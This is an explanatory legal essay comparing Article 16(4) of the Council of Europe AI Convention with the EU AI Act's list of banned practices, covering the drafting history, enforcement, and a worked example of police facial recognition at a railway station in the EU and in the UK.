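# The Council of Europe AI Convention and the EU AI Act on banning uses of AI

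## What the Convention and the AI Act are, and what Article 16(4) requires

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is an international treaty that aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and dates from the same year. Both contain rules to protect people's rights from harmful uses of AI, but only the AI Act lists banned practices. Article 16(4) of the Convention instead requires each state that joins to assess for itself whether some uses call for a ban, a temporary halt or another measure.

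### Two organisations, two kinds of law

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is older than the EU and separate from it, though people often mistake it for a part of the EU. It has 46 member states with around 700 million inhabitants, and it works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, Hernández Ramos (2025) singles out the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that enforces it among the organisation's achievements. When he wrote, he chaired its Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had negotiated the AI treaty. The EU has 27 member states, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe. Its institutions make law that applies inside those states, and they adopted the AI Act under their power to regulate the EU's internal market.

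The Convention binds only its "Parties", meaning the states that have ratified it, and the EU once it has done so. Article 1(2) of the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each Party to "adopt or maintain" suitable laws, administrative steps or other measures. A Party whose existing law already meets this requirement can therefore maintain it and need not pass anything new. The Convention does not bind companies directly, so any duties they have come from the law of the country where they operate.

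An EU regulation applies directly to the companies and public authorities that supply or use AI in the EU, without such an intermediate step. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, Parona (2025) notes that the AI Act has 113 articles, 13 annexes and national authorities to enforce them, while the Convention has 36 mostly short articles, with provisions on enforcement that he calls "scant". Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or traits in a way that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context), the bulk scraping of facial images for recognition databases, and most live biometric identification by police. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

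### The duty to manage risk

Article 16(4) is the last of four paragraphs in the Convention's article on risk management. Article 16(1) requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16(2), those measures must reflect how severe and how probable the harm is, continue through a system's whole life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected and require testing before first use. Article 16(3) requires each Party to have measures that seek to ensure that harmful effects are "adequately addressed".

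The Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers Article 16 in paragraphs 105 to 112. The report is not binding, and according to its opening note it is not an authoritative interpretation, though it may help readers understand the text. The drafters wanted a uniform approach to identifying and evaluating risk (paragraph 106), but they assumed that each Party is best placed to choose its own rules. A Party may therefore sort AI systems into risk classes by law, leave the assessment to the people who run them, or combine the two (paragraph 107). Assessors should consider how long a harm would last and whether it could be reversed, and they may also weigh the benefits to society (paragraph 108). An initial assessment is only a first step, since the systems and the conditions of their use change (paragraph 109).

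A Party that complies with the first three paragraphs of Article 16 will already be examining how AI affects people's rights. Article 16(4) applies when the Party finds a use that it thinks should perhaps be stopped entirely.

### Article 16(4), phrase by phrase

The clause first states that each Party "shall assess the need", and in a treaty "shall" marks an obligation. The drafters used weaker wording in some other provisions. Under Article 13, on controlled environments for testing AI, each Party is only "called upon" to act, and under Article 19, on public consultation, it must only "seek to ensure" a result. A Party also cannot opt out of Article 16(4) when it ratifies, because Article 34 of the Convention allows only one kind of reservation, for federal states whose central government lacks power over their regions. The European Commission's 2025 proposal that the EU conclude the Convention,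 which EU Monitor reproduces, paraphrases the clause less strongly, with "should assess" in place of "shall assess".

Article 16(4) requires a Party only to assess the need for a ban or other measures. Articles 16(1) and 16(3) require it to "adopt or maintain measures", but Article 16(4) does not use those words. It also sets no deadline or form for the assessment and does not require the Party to publish the result.

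Each Party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures", and the treaty text does not rank these options. A moratorium is a temporary halt that lasts until someone reviews it or until stated conditions are met. The third option is very broad, because paragraph 20 of the Explanatory Report says that measures under the Convention can include guidance, circulars and internal procedures as well as legislation. A government that responds to a troubling use with a stricter authorisation procedure has therefore taken the kind of measure the clause covers.

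Under paragraph 112 of the commentary, a Party should consider a ban or a moratorium only where it judges that a particular use of AI poses an "unacceptable risk" to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It may then examine whether any available measures would reduce that risk. The drafters gave this step as an example of further consideration, so mitigation need not always come first, though the paragraph clearly suggests that order. A ban should also come with a review procedure, so that the Party can lift it once the risk has fallen or good safeguards exist, or extend it to new unacceptable practices. This makes a ban under Article 16(4) provisional. The drafters also noted the importance of public consultation when a Party discusses such measures.

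The words "certain uses" also limit the clause. A Party assesses a particular use, such as scanning a crowd for wanted persons, and need not judge facial recognition technology as a whole, which is also used to unlock phones. The treaty has no annex of suspect uses, and the clause gives no examples. Hernández Ramos lists among the Convention's main characteristics that it identifies no prohibited uses and makes each Party responsible for considering a prohibition.

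The duty in Article 16(4) applies where a Party "considers such uses incompatible" with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 111 of the Explanatory Report confirms that each Party determines what is incompatible and whether the situation calls for a ban, a moratorium or a milder measure. The clause sets no outside standard by which another state could assess a Party's finding.

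Read literally, the phrase also means that a government has to assess a use only after concluding that it is incompatible with human rights, although one would expect the assessment to come first. The assessment in Article 16(4) therefore concerns only the remedy, and a government that never forms a view on any use would never trigger the duty. Article 16(1) resolves this problem because it already obliges the Party to examine the risks, and any finding of incompatibility should come out of that work.

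Article 16(4) therefore requires little. Once a Party considers a use of AI incompatible with the values that the clause names, it must assess whether to ban it, halt it or respond in some other way. The Party itself decides whether a use is incompatible and how to respond.

### What the Convention covers

The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The rules on who is accountable for such a system differ between the public and private sectors.

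Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party must apply the whole Convention to what its public authorities do with AI, and to what private firms do with it on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's camera network. "Public authority" includes regional and municipal bodies. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the Convention's purpose. The Party can do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to those actors, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, and it may change the declaration later.

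This choice affects Article 16(4) because Article 16 makes up Chapter V. If a supermarket chain scans its customers' faces for its own purposes, a Party that has extended Chapters II to VI to the private sector must apply Article 16(4) to that use as it would to a police use. A Party that has chosen other measures must still address the risks, but it has not undertaken to do so through Article 16(4). Under paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, even voluntary measures can be enough. The drafters expected these Parties to develop their approach over time (paragraph 30), but the Parties are not obliged to do so.

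Three fields fall wholly or partly outside the treaty:

- **National security.** A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law, including human rights law (Article 3(2)).
- **National defence.** Such matters are outside the Convention altogether (Article 3(4)), as they are outside the Council of Europe's own statute.
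- **Research and development.** Work on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 3(3)). A trial of facial recognition on real passengers in a real station would presumably lose the exemption.

The national security exception could exempt a good deal of surveillance from the Convention if governments read it broadly. Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report narrows it. The Convention still covers regular police work to prevent, detect and prosecute crime, including work on threats to public security, so long as national security interests are not at stake. If a system serves both national security and other purposes, the Convention covers its other uses. A government could still classify a police programme as national security, and the Convention doesn't define the term in a way that others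 could use to contest the classification.

### A state that assesses and does nothing

Suppose the police of a Party to the Convention run facial recognition on the cameras in every large railway station to check each passer-by against a list of wanted people. The interior ministry writes an assessment of the practice, and the government then decides to change nothing. Has the Party complied with Article 16(4)?

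On a sceptical reading, the state has complied with Article 16(4) whatever its assessment contains, and the clause is an empty duty. If the ministry found the practice compatible with human rights, the clause's condition was never met. If it found the practice incompatible, it had to assess the need for a measure, and it did so and found no need. The Convention has no court to correct either conclusion. Under Article 29, Parties that disagree about how the Convention applies must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and there are no fines.

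On the other reading, the clause imposes a procedural duty. The government may reach its own answer, but it must carry out the assessment, and others can ask for evidence that it did. Three provisions support this reading. Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties, where all Parties sit, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Under Article 23, the Conference can identify problems in how Parties apply the treaty and make specific recommendations. These are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith, according to paragraph 132 of the Explanatory Report. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial domestic mechanism with the powers and resources to oversee compliance with the Convention's obligations, which include Article 16(4). In the railway case, a data protection authority with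 this role could ask the ministry for its assessment, whom it consulted and which safeguards it considered.

The reporting and oversight arrangements have weak points. Article 24 does not mention Article 16(4). It requires each Party to report on what it has done to give effect to Article 3(1). Article 3(1) applies the Convention to public authorities, so a complete report ought to cover decisions about bans, but a government could write one with little detail. Much will depend on the format of the reports, which the Conference sets. The Conference also has no fixed calendar. Under the treaty text, the Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", but paragraph 131 of the commentary allows this only at the request of a majority of the Parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body. Each Party's own oversight mechanism may be a unit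 inside a government body, provided that it is independent enough in its work (paragraph 142).

Even so, the procedural reading is better. It gives effect to the word "shall" and fits the rest of Article 16, which requires monitoring and documentation. The sceptical reading is right that nobody can use Article 16(4) to force a government to adopt a ban if it has done its assessment and does not want one. But it leaves out the rest of the treaty. A government that never examined the station cameras would have trouble showing that it had met Article 16(1).

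A government would be in a worse position still if its own ministry found the cameras incompatible with human rights and it then did nothing. Article 16(3) requires measures that seek to ensure that harmful effects are adequately addressed, and Article 4 requires measures to keep the use of AI consistent with the Party's existing human rights obligations, which Article 21 leaves unchanged. If the Party is a member of the Council of Europe, those obligations include the ones under the European Convention on Human Rights, so a traveller whose face the cameras had scanned could take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. The ministry's assessment would then be useful evidence against the government.

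## 2019 to 2024: how one text came to ban and the other did not

An early draft of the Convention, dated June 2022, would have forbidden public authorities to use biometrics to identify people, but the next draft, six months later, contained no list of bans. Meanwhile, the AI Act's list of banned practices grew from four in the first proposal to eight in the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

### Both texts begin with bans

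The Council of Europe started first, in September 2019, when its Committee of Ministers set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. In its December 2020 study, CAHAI discussed what form a treaty might take. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that an ordinary convention imposes concrete duties and gives people rights, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in carrying them out. CAHAI saw three advantages in a framework convention: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, more states would agree to be bound by it, and it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

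In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act. The proposal banned four practices it classed as an "unacceptable risk": harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities, and, with some exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

CAHAI used the same phrase in its final paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), which it adopted in December 2021 and sent to the ministers. Paragraph 21 recommended that a treaty provide for "the possibility of putting a full or partial moratorium or ban" on applications that present an unacceptable risk. CAHAI drew attention to some systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions, especially if they lead to mass surveillance,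 and to social scoring that determines access to essential services. It said that these "may require particular attention" but did not propose to ban them. It allowed for legitimate exceptions and wanted a ban only if no other measure was feasible and equally efficient. The Commission later overstated this position in its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), which summarised CAHAI as holding that applications with unacceptable risks "should be banned".

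On 30 June 2022 the Committee of Ministers instructed CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to write a binding treaty "focused on general common principles". The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a proposal by CAI's Chair, bears the same date. Article 14 listed practices that "shall be banned":

- the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions;
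- social scoring to determine access to essential services;
- any other use by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, pursue no legitimate aim and are unnecessary in a democratic society.

Read literally, the ban on biometrics went much further than the Commission's proposal. It had no exception for serious crime and was not limited to live identification or public places, so it would have stopped police from searching a database for a murder suspect's face. It did not cover private companies, but the ban on social scoring did. The Commission had proposed banning social scoring only by public authorities.

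For uses outside this list, Article 13 of the zero draft kept CAHAI's idea that states should be able to ban them, but changed the condition. CAHAI would have ruled out a ban only if a feasible and equally efficient alternative existed. Under Article 13, a state should consider a ban only if "no other measures" were available to mitigate the risk, so even a weak safeguard might have been enough to prevent one.

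### The list disappears from one text and grows in the other

ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that CAI first discussed the zero draft on 21–23 September 2022, with a deadline of November 2023 for the treaty. At the meeting, the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the treaty with the AI Act. Global Partners Digital (2022), an observer organisation, reported that this effectively barred EU member states from negotiating individually. The Commission had already asked the EU's governments in August for a mandate to negotiate for the whole EU. It argued that the treaty overlapped so heavily with the AI Act that only the EU had the power to conclude it. Eight civil society organisations objected to the delay in a joint statement, which CADE reported in *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*. The governments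 granted a mandate in November 2022.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which appeared on 6 January, dropped Article 14's list. Under the new Article 24(3), each Party had to "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban where its "competent domestic authority" considered this appropriate and necessary. The draft also removed the phrase "unacceptable levels of risk" and the independent procedure for reviewing a ban. But it no longer required that no other measure be available, which made it easier for a state to justify a ban. A trace of the old list's third item remained in Article 5, which required any interference with human rights by a public authority to be lawful and necessary in a democratic society.

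By then the EU's list of bans was growing. The member states' governments, which sit in the Council of the EU, had agreed their position in December 2022. They extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. But they kept the police exceptions for live biometric identification and widened them, for example to cover threats to critical infrastructure. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It wanted to ban live biometric identification in public places for everyone, with no exceptions, and it added several new bans.

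Three weeks later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) strengthened the clause in one respect. The January text had called only for the possibility of a moratorium or ban, but Article 15(3) required each Party to take the measures needed to "put in place mechanisms" for one. It applied to uses that "are considered incompatible" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but did not specify who would decide this. It also added the words "or other appropriate measures", so a state could have a mechanism for something milder than a ban. An asterisk marked the whole article as a proposal by the Chair that the committee had not yet discussed.

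Parliament and the governments reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Parliament got most of its new bans in some form. The governments got what they wanted most on facial recognition, which was for police to be allowed to use it live to look for certain victims, prevent grave threats and find people suspected of listed serious crimes. The table leaves out the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which appeared in all three versions.

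| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Ban for police, with exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions |
| Biometric identification in recorded footage of public places | No ban | Ban, except for police with a court's permission in serious cases | No ban |
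| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | No ban | Ban | Ban if based only on profiling or personality traits |

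The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) came ten days after the deal. It kept the July wording on bans, but the whole article was in square brackets, which negotiators use for text they have not agreed on.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (March 2024) made the decisive change. It no longer required a Party to put mechanisms in place, only to "assess the need" for measures. It also changed "are considered" to "it considers", which left the judgement to each Party. Changing "and the rule of law" to "or the rule of law" did broaden the clause, because a use now had to be incompatible with only one of the three values. The preamble opposes the use of AI for "repressive purposes", including unlawful surveillance and censorship, but a preamble does not impose a ban.

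CAI approved this text at its last negotiating meeting, in Strasbourg on 11–14 March. The European Parliament voted for the AI Act in the same city on 13 March.

### Why the texts diverged

Nobody outside the negotiations can say with confidence which governments had the list removed. Stoyanova found that the drafting group met confidentially and that the public papers of CAI's ten plenary meetings do not show what individual states wanted. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the last meeting is typical. It records that the Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asked everyone for flexibility, but not who made which concessions.

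The civil liberties group Statewatch published a leaked compilation of comments on the zero draft from September 2022. In *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, it noted that the UK, unlike several other delegations, had not called for the treaty to cover the private sector, and considered this close to the US position. That was a separate dispute, and it does not show that either government opposed the bans. The explanations for the treaty's lack of a list of bans therefore rest on the structure and timing of the talks.

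Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations make law. The EU adopts a regulation by a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, and a government that loses the vote is still bound. A state that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, so CAI needed a text that 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, could accept. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) could give an opinion on the treaty before the ministers adopted it, but could not amend it. The European Parliament can amend a law, and most of the new bans in the AI Act came from its amendments.

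The Commission had proposed four bans before Parliament voted, so Parliament's role does not explain why the AI Act had any. Parliament also lost to the governments on live facial recognition. Governments therefore resisted a complete ban on police biometrics in the EU too, where they had less power to block one.

The kind of law also explains some of the difference. The AI Act regulates a market and threatens companies with large fines, so it has to define precisely what they may not sell or use. A framework treaty can leave this to its Parties, and the ministers had asked for general principles. When the revised zero draft came out, *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI* (2023), a commentary by a French research chair on AI regulation, reported that the negotiators "seem to agree" on a broad framework that later rules could supplement. This form made it easy to drop the list of bans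 but did not require it, since the original zero draft was also a draft framework convention and contained such a list.

The Explanatory Report gives the reason that each Party is best placed to choose its rules. This is convincing for the method of risk assessment, because countries have different regulators and legal traditions. It is a weaker reason for having no bans at all, because human rights treaties exist partly to take some choices away from governments, as the European Convention on Human Rights does by prohibiting torture.

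The EU also had an interest in avoiding the zero draft's list. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) proposed 24 instructions for the EU's negotiators, none of which was to seek a ban. The negotiators were to seek a treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act, including any changes still to come, and that took account of the interests of law enforcement. Article 14 of the zero draft was hard to reconcile with these aims because it forbade police uses of biometrics that the Commission's proposed AI Act allowed. If the article had survived, the EU would have had to tighten its own law or stay out of the treaty.

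The list vanished while the EU was settling its mandate, which is consistent with the unfinished AI Act being the cause. But the unfinished Act cannot explain the final weakening of the clause. From December 2023 the EU knew what it would ban and could have accepted a treaty with the same bans and exceptions, yet the clause became weaker over the next three months. CAI's public papers do not show whether the EU proposed such a treaty. The need for every state's consent better explains the final weakening.

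### The precedent of human cloning

A Council of Europe treaty can ban a technology outright, and one already does. The organisation opened the Oviedo Convention, on human rights and biomedicine, for signature in 1997. In January 1998, less than a year after scientists announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, it added a protocol on cloning. Article 1 of the protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and Article 2 allows no derogation from that ban.

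Human cloning was easier to ban than facial recognition. By 1998, nobody had cloned a human being, few governments wanted to allow it, and the drafters could define the act in a sentence. By 2022, police forces in Europe, including London's, were already using live facial recognition, and the EU's institutions could not agree on the exceptions to a ban.

The biomedicine treaties also show that bans can deter states from joining. Only about two dozen states have ratified the cloning protocol. Germany and the UK never signed even the Oviedo Convention, which has several bans of its own. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in drafting that convention but didn't sign it either. States also had other objections to it, so its bans are only part of the reason they stayed out.

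The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, however, shows that a treaty can contain prohibitions and still attract states from outside Europe, at least when the prohibitions apply to criminals. It requires every Party to make acts such as breaking into computer systems a crime, and the United States, Canada and Japan have all joined. CAHAI cited it as a model of wide membership, with 66 Parties at the time. The prohibitions in the zero draft applied mostly to governments, which are less likely to agree to restrictions on their own conduct.

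### The dispute over red lines

The most persistent critic of the missing list sat in the EU's own delegation to CAI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, objected to the Commission's instructions in *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022). It wanted the EU to seek a treaty ban on:

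- social scoring by public authorities and companies alike;
- automated recognition of people in public places, whether by face, gait, voice or another feature, in any context;
- sorting people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation on the basis of biometric data;
- systems without proven scientific validity, such as the polygraph;
- predicting individual crimes by profiling;
- inferring emotions, except for uses such as health and research.

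The EDPS argued that these practices would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality in human rights law, or even damage the essence of human dignity. For biometric identification, it gave the example of a station or airport where a system processes every passenger's face to find a few people. On this view, a ban would only state in advance what courts should conclude, so people would not have to wait years for a judgment.

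In a statement before CAI's last negotiating meeting, the EDPS (2024) added the practical argument that named red lines would let developers and users know in advance what they may not do. It expected states to apply such a general text in different ways. The EDPS also complained that the latest drafts of the treaty and of the Explanatory Report contained no clear criteria and no example of a prohibited use. It pointed to the cloning protocol as a model. It recalled that red lines had received "very broad support" in CAHAI, though the paper that CAHAI adopted only raised the possibility of a ban.

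Civil society groups had been unhappy since at least 2021, when several of those involved in CAHAI's work said that even its recommendations "fall far short of what is needed", according to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*. At the end of the March 2024 meeting, the European network of national human rights institutions protested about both the content of the text and how CAI had examined it, and the committee "took note", according to the meeting report.

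Defenders of the treaty emphasize its reach. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, said it responded to the need for a standard "supported by states in different continents", in remarks that CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces. Research on human rights treaties gives this some support. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes a trade-off in which fewer states ratify a treaty if its provisions are rigid. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay did sign the Convention, but no state had ratified it when Stoyanova wrote in 2025. A government gives up little by signing alone, so the signatures are weak evidence that wider participation justified less rigid provisions.

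A further defence is that general wording lasts longer than a list, which new technology can make outdated. But the drafters could have put a list of banned uses in an appendix that the Parties could revise by unanimous agreement, without amending the treaty, as the zero draft did with the method for assessing risk. They could also have given examples in the Explanatory Report without forcing any state to ban anything.

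The defenders' better reply is that the Convention leaves room for later instruments, as its preamble recognises. States that want a common ban on a practice such as social scoring could negotiate a protocol, as they did for cloning, and states that object could stay in the Convention without joining the protocol. The protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, which would probably be those least likely to use the practice anyway.

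## What the EU bans, and the same use under the Convention

Article 5 of the AI Act bans ten practices. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU added the other two in 2026, and they have applied since 2 December of that year. Almost every ban has qualifying words that leave part of the practice legal.

### The banned practices

Companies and public bodies may not supply or use AI systems that:

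- manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm;
- exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm;
- score people over time by their behaviour or traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context;
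- predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits;
- build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces from the internet or camera footage, if the scraping is untargeted;
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation on the basis of biometric data, except when labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data;
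- identify people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes (this ban covers only use, not supply);
- generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent;
- generate child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence, for example for criminal investigators.

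Like the Convention, the AI Act has exclusions for national security, defence and research, and they apply to the bans too. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret these exclusions narrowly.

### Social scoring and scraping

A bank that rates loan applicants by their income and debts is not engaged in banned social scoring, because the data are relevant to the decision. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give an example of banned scoring, in which a welfare agency estimates a claimant's risk of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or whether the household has an internet connection. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another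 acts on it.

The ban on scraping does not depend on proof of harm and has no exception for the police. Its limits come from the words "untargeted" and "facial recognition databases". Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover police who collect online pictures of one suspect, because that is targeted. It also does not cover a company that collects faces only to train an image generator, because the company is not building a tool to recognise anyone. The ban covers creating or expanding a database but does not mention searching an existing one. Data protection law partly fills this gap. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used it to fine Clearview AI, a US company that sells searches of scraped faces, €30.5 million.

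The guidelines also narrow other bans. Article 5 bars a call centre from using AI to infer emotions from its employees' voices, but not from its customers' voices. The ban on crime prediction concerns individuals, so it generally does not cover software that predicts which districts will have burglaries. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that authorities must assess each case individually.

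### The bans added in 2026

The two newest bans come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was mainly meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms 2 December 2026 as the start date.

A supplier breaks the new rules if its system is intended to make the forbidden material, as "nudification" apps are. It also breaks them if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban if its safeguards are poor. A user breaks the rules only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The ban on intimate images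 does not cover cartoonish depictions or edits that do not make an existing picture more revealing or explicit. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The Commission must review the list of bans every year, though only Parliament and the governments can change it. The Commission's first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It concluded that the original bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover sexual deepfakes, because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. In 2025, most member states had told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list. When the report appeared in May 2026, the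 Omnibus was already going through the legislative process.

### Fines and enforcement

The rules on fines have applied since 2 August 2025, six months after the first bans took effect. The maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for small companies it is whichever is lower. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks a ban may face no fine.

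Published accounts differ on when enforcement became possible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, when the rules on fines took effect, while the European Commission gives 2 August 2026, the date for the rules on supervision. In its May 2026 report, the Commission wrote that member states were still designating their authorities and had little practical experience with the bans. The Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action in about the first year. Courts have therefore had little chance to interpret the qualifying words.

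### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on real-time remote biometric identification covers streets, stations, shops and other places open to the public, but not border controls or prisons. It does not cover a passport gate that compares one traveller with one document. Police cannot avoid the ban by recording a crowd and scanning the footage a minute later, because identification counts as real-time unless there is a significant delay. Under the guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place.

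Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes, the last two of which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the provision:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist attack;
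- finding or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if its maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Annex II lists 16 kinds of offence, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft. Denmark is not bound by the rule on live police use, and Ireland is bound only in part, because both have opt-outs from EU law on policing.

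The Act classes identification from recorded footage as "high-risk" rather than banning it. To search recordings for a particular suspect, police will need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours. They will not need it for the first identification of an unknown suspect from evidence linked to the crime. They may not run untargeted searches of recordings with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, national law and the EU's data protection rules for police govern these searches.

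### The station in an EU state

Suppose a police force wants to scan everyone who enters a city-centre station and compare their faces live with a watchlist. A few people on the list are murder suspects. Most are wanted for theft or for missing a court date. In an EU state that is fully bound by the rule, the force has to go through these steps:

1. **Find a national law.** The AI Act does not itself authorise live identification. The state must have passed a law that allows it, and that law may permit fewer purposes than the Act or none. Without such a law, the plan ends here.
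2. **Cut the watchlist.** The force has to remove everyone whose case does not fit one of the permitted purposes, including the people wanted for theft. It may use the system only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted individuals.
3. **Assess and register.** The force must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case it may start before registering, but must then register without undue delay.
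4. **Get authorisation.** A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, describes the exception for justified urgency, under which police may begin first but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
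5. **Check any match.** Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use.

The force therefore cannot scan the station every day against its general watchlist. It could get permission for a short operation to find a named murder suspect who is likely to pass through.

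### The same station in the United Kingdom

The AI Act does not bind British police. The UK has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so Article 16(4) does not bind the government either. As a signatory, the UK need only refrain from acts that would defeat the Convention's purpose. Whether the police may scan the station therefore depends on British law and the UK's other human rights obligations.

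Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology has spread across police forces and private companies anyway. Police rely on their general powers and must comply with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court did not forbid the technology, and forces kept using it under revised policies.

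In England, the force could keep the people wanted for theft on its watchlist if its policy allowed this and the operation was necessary and proportionate. A senior officer would normally authorise the operation, and the force would not need a judge's approval.

British police have used facial recognition since 2017, according to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition technology use*. London's Metropolitan Police reported that live scanning of more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits facial recognition with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year.

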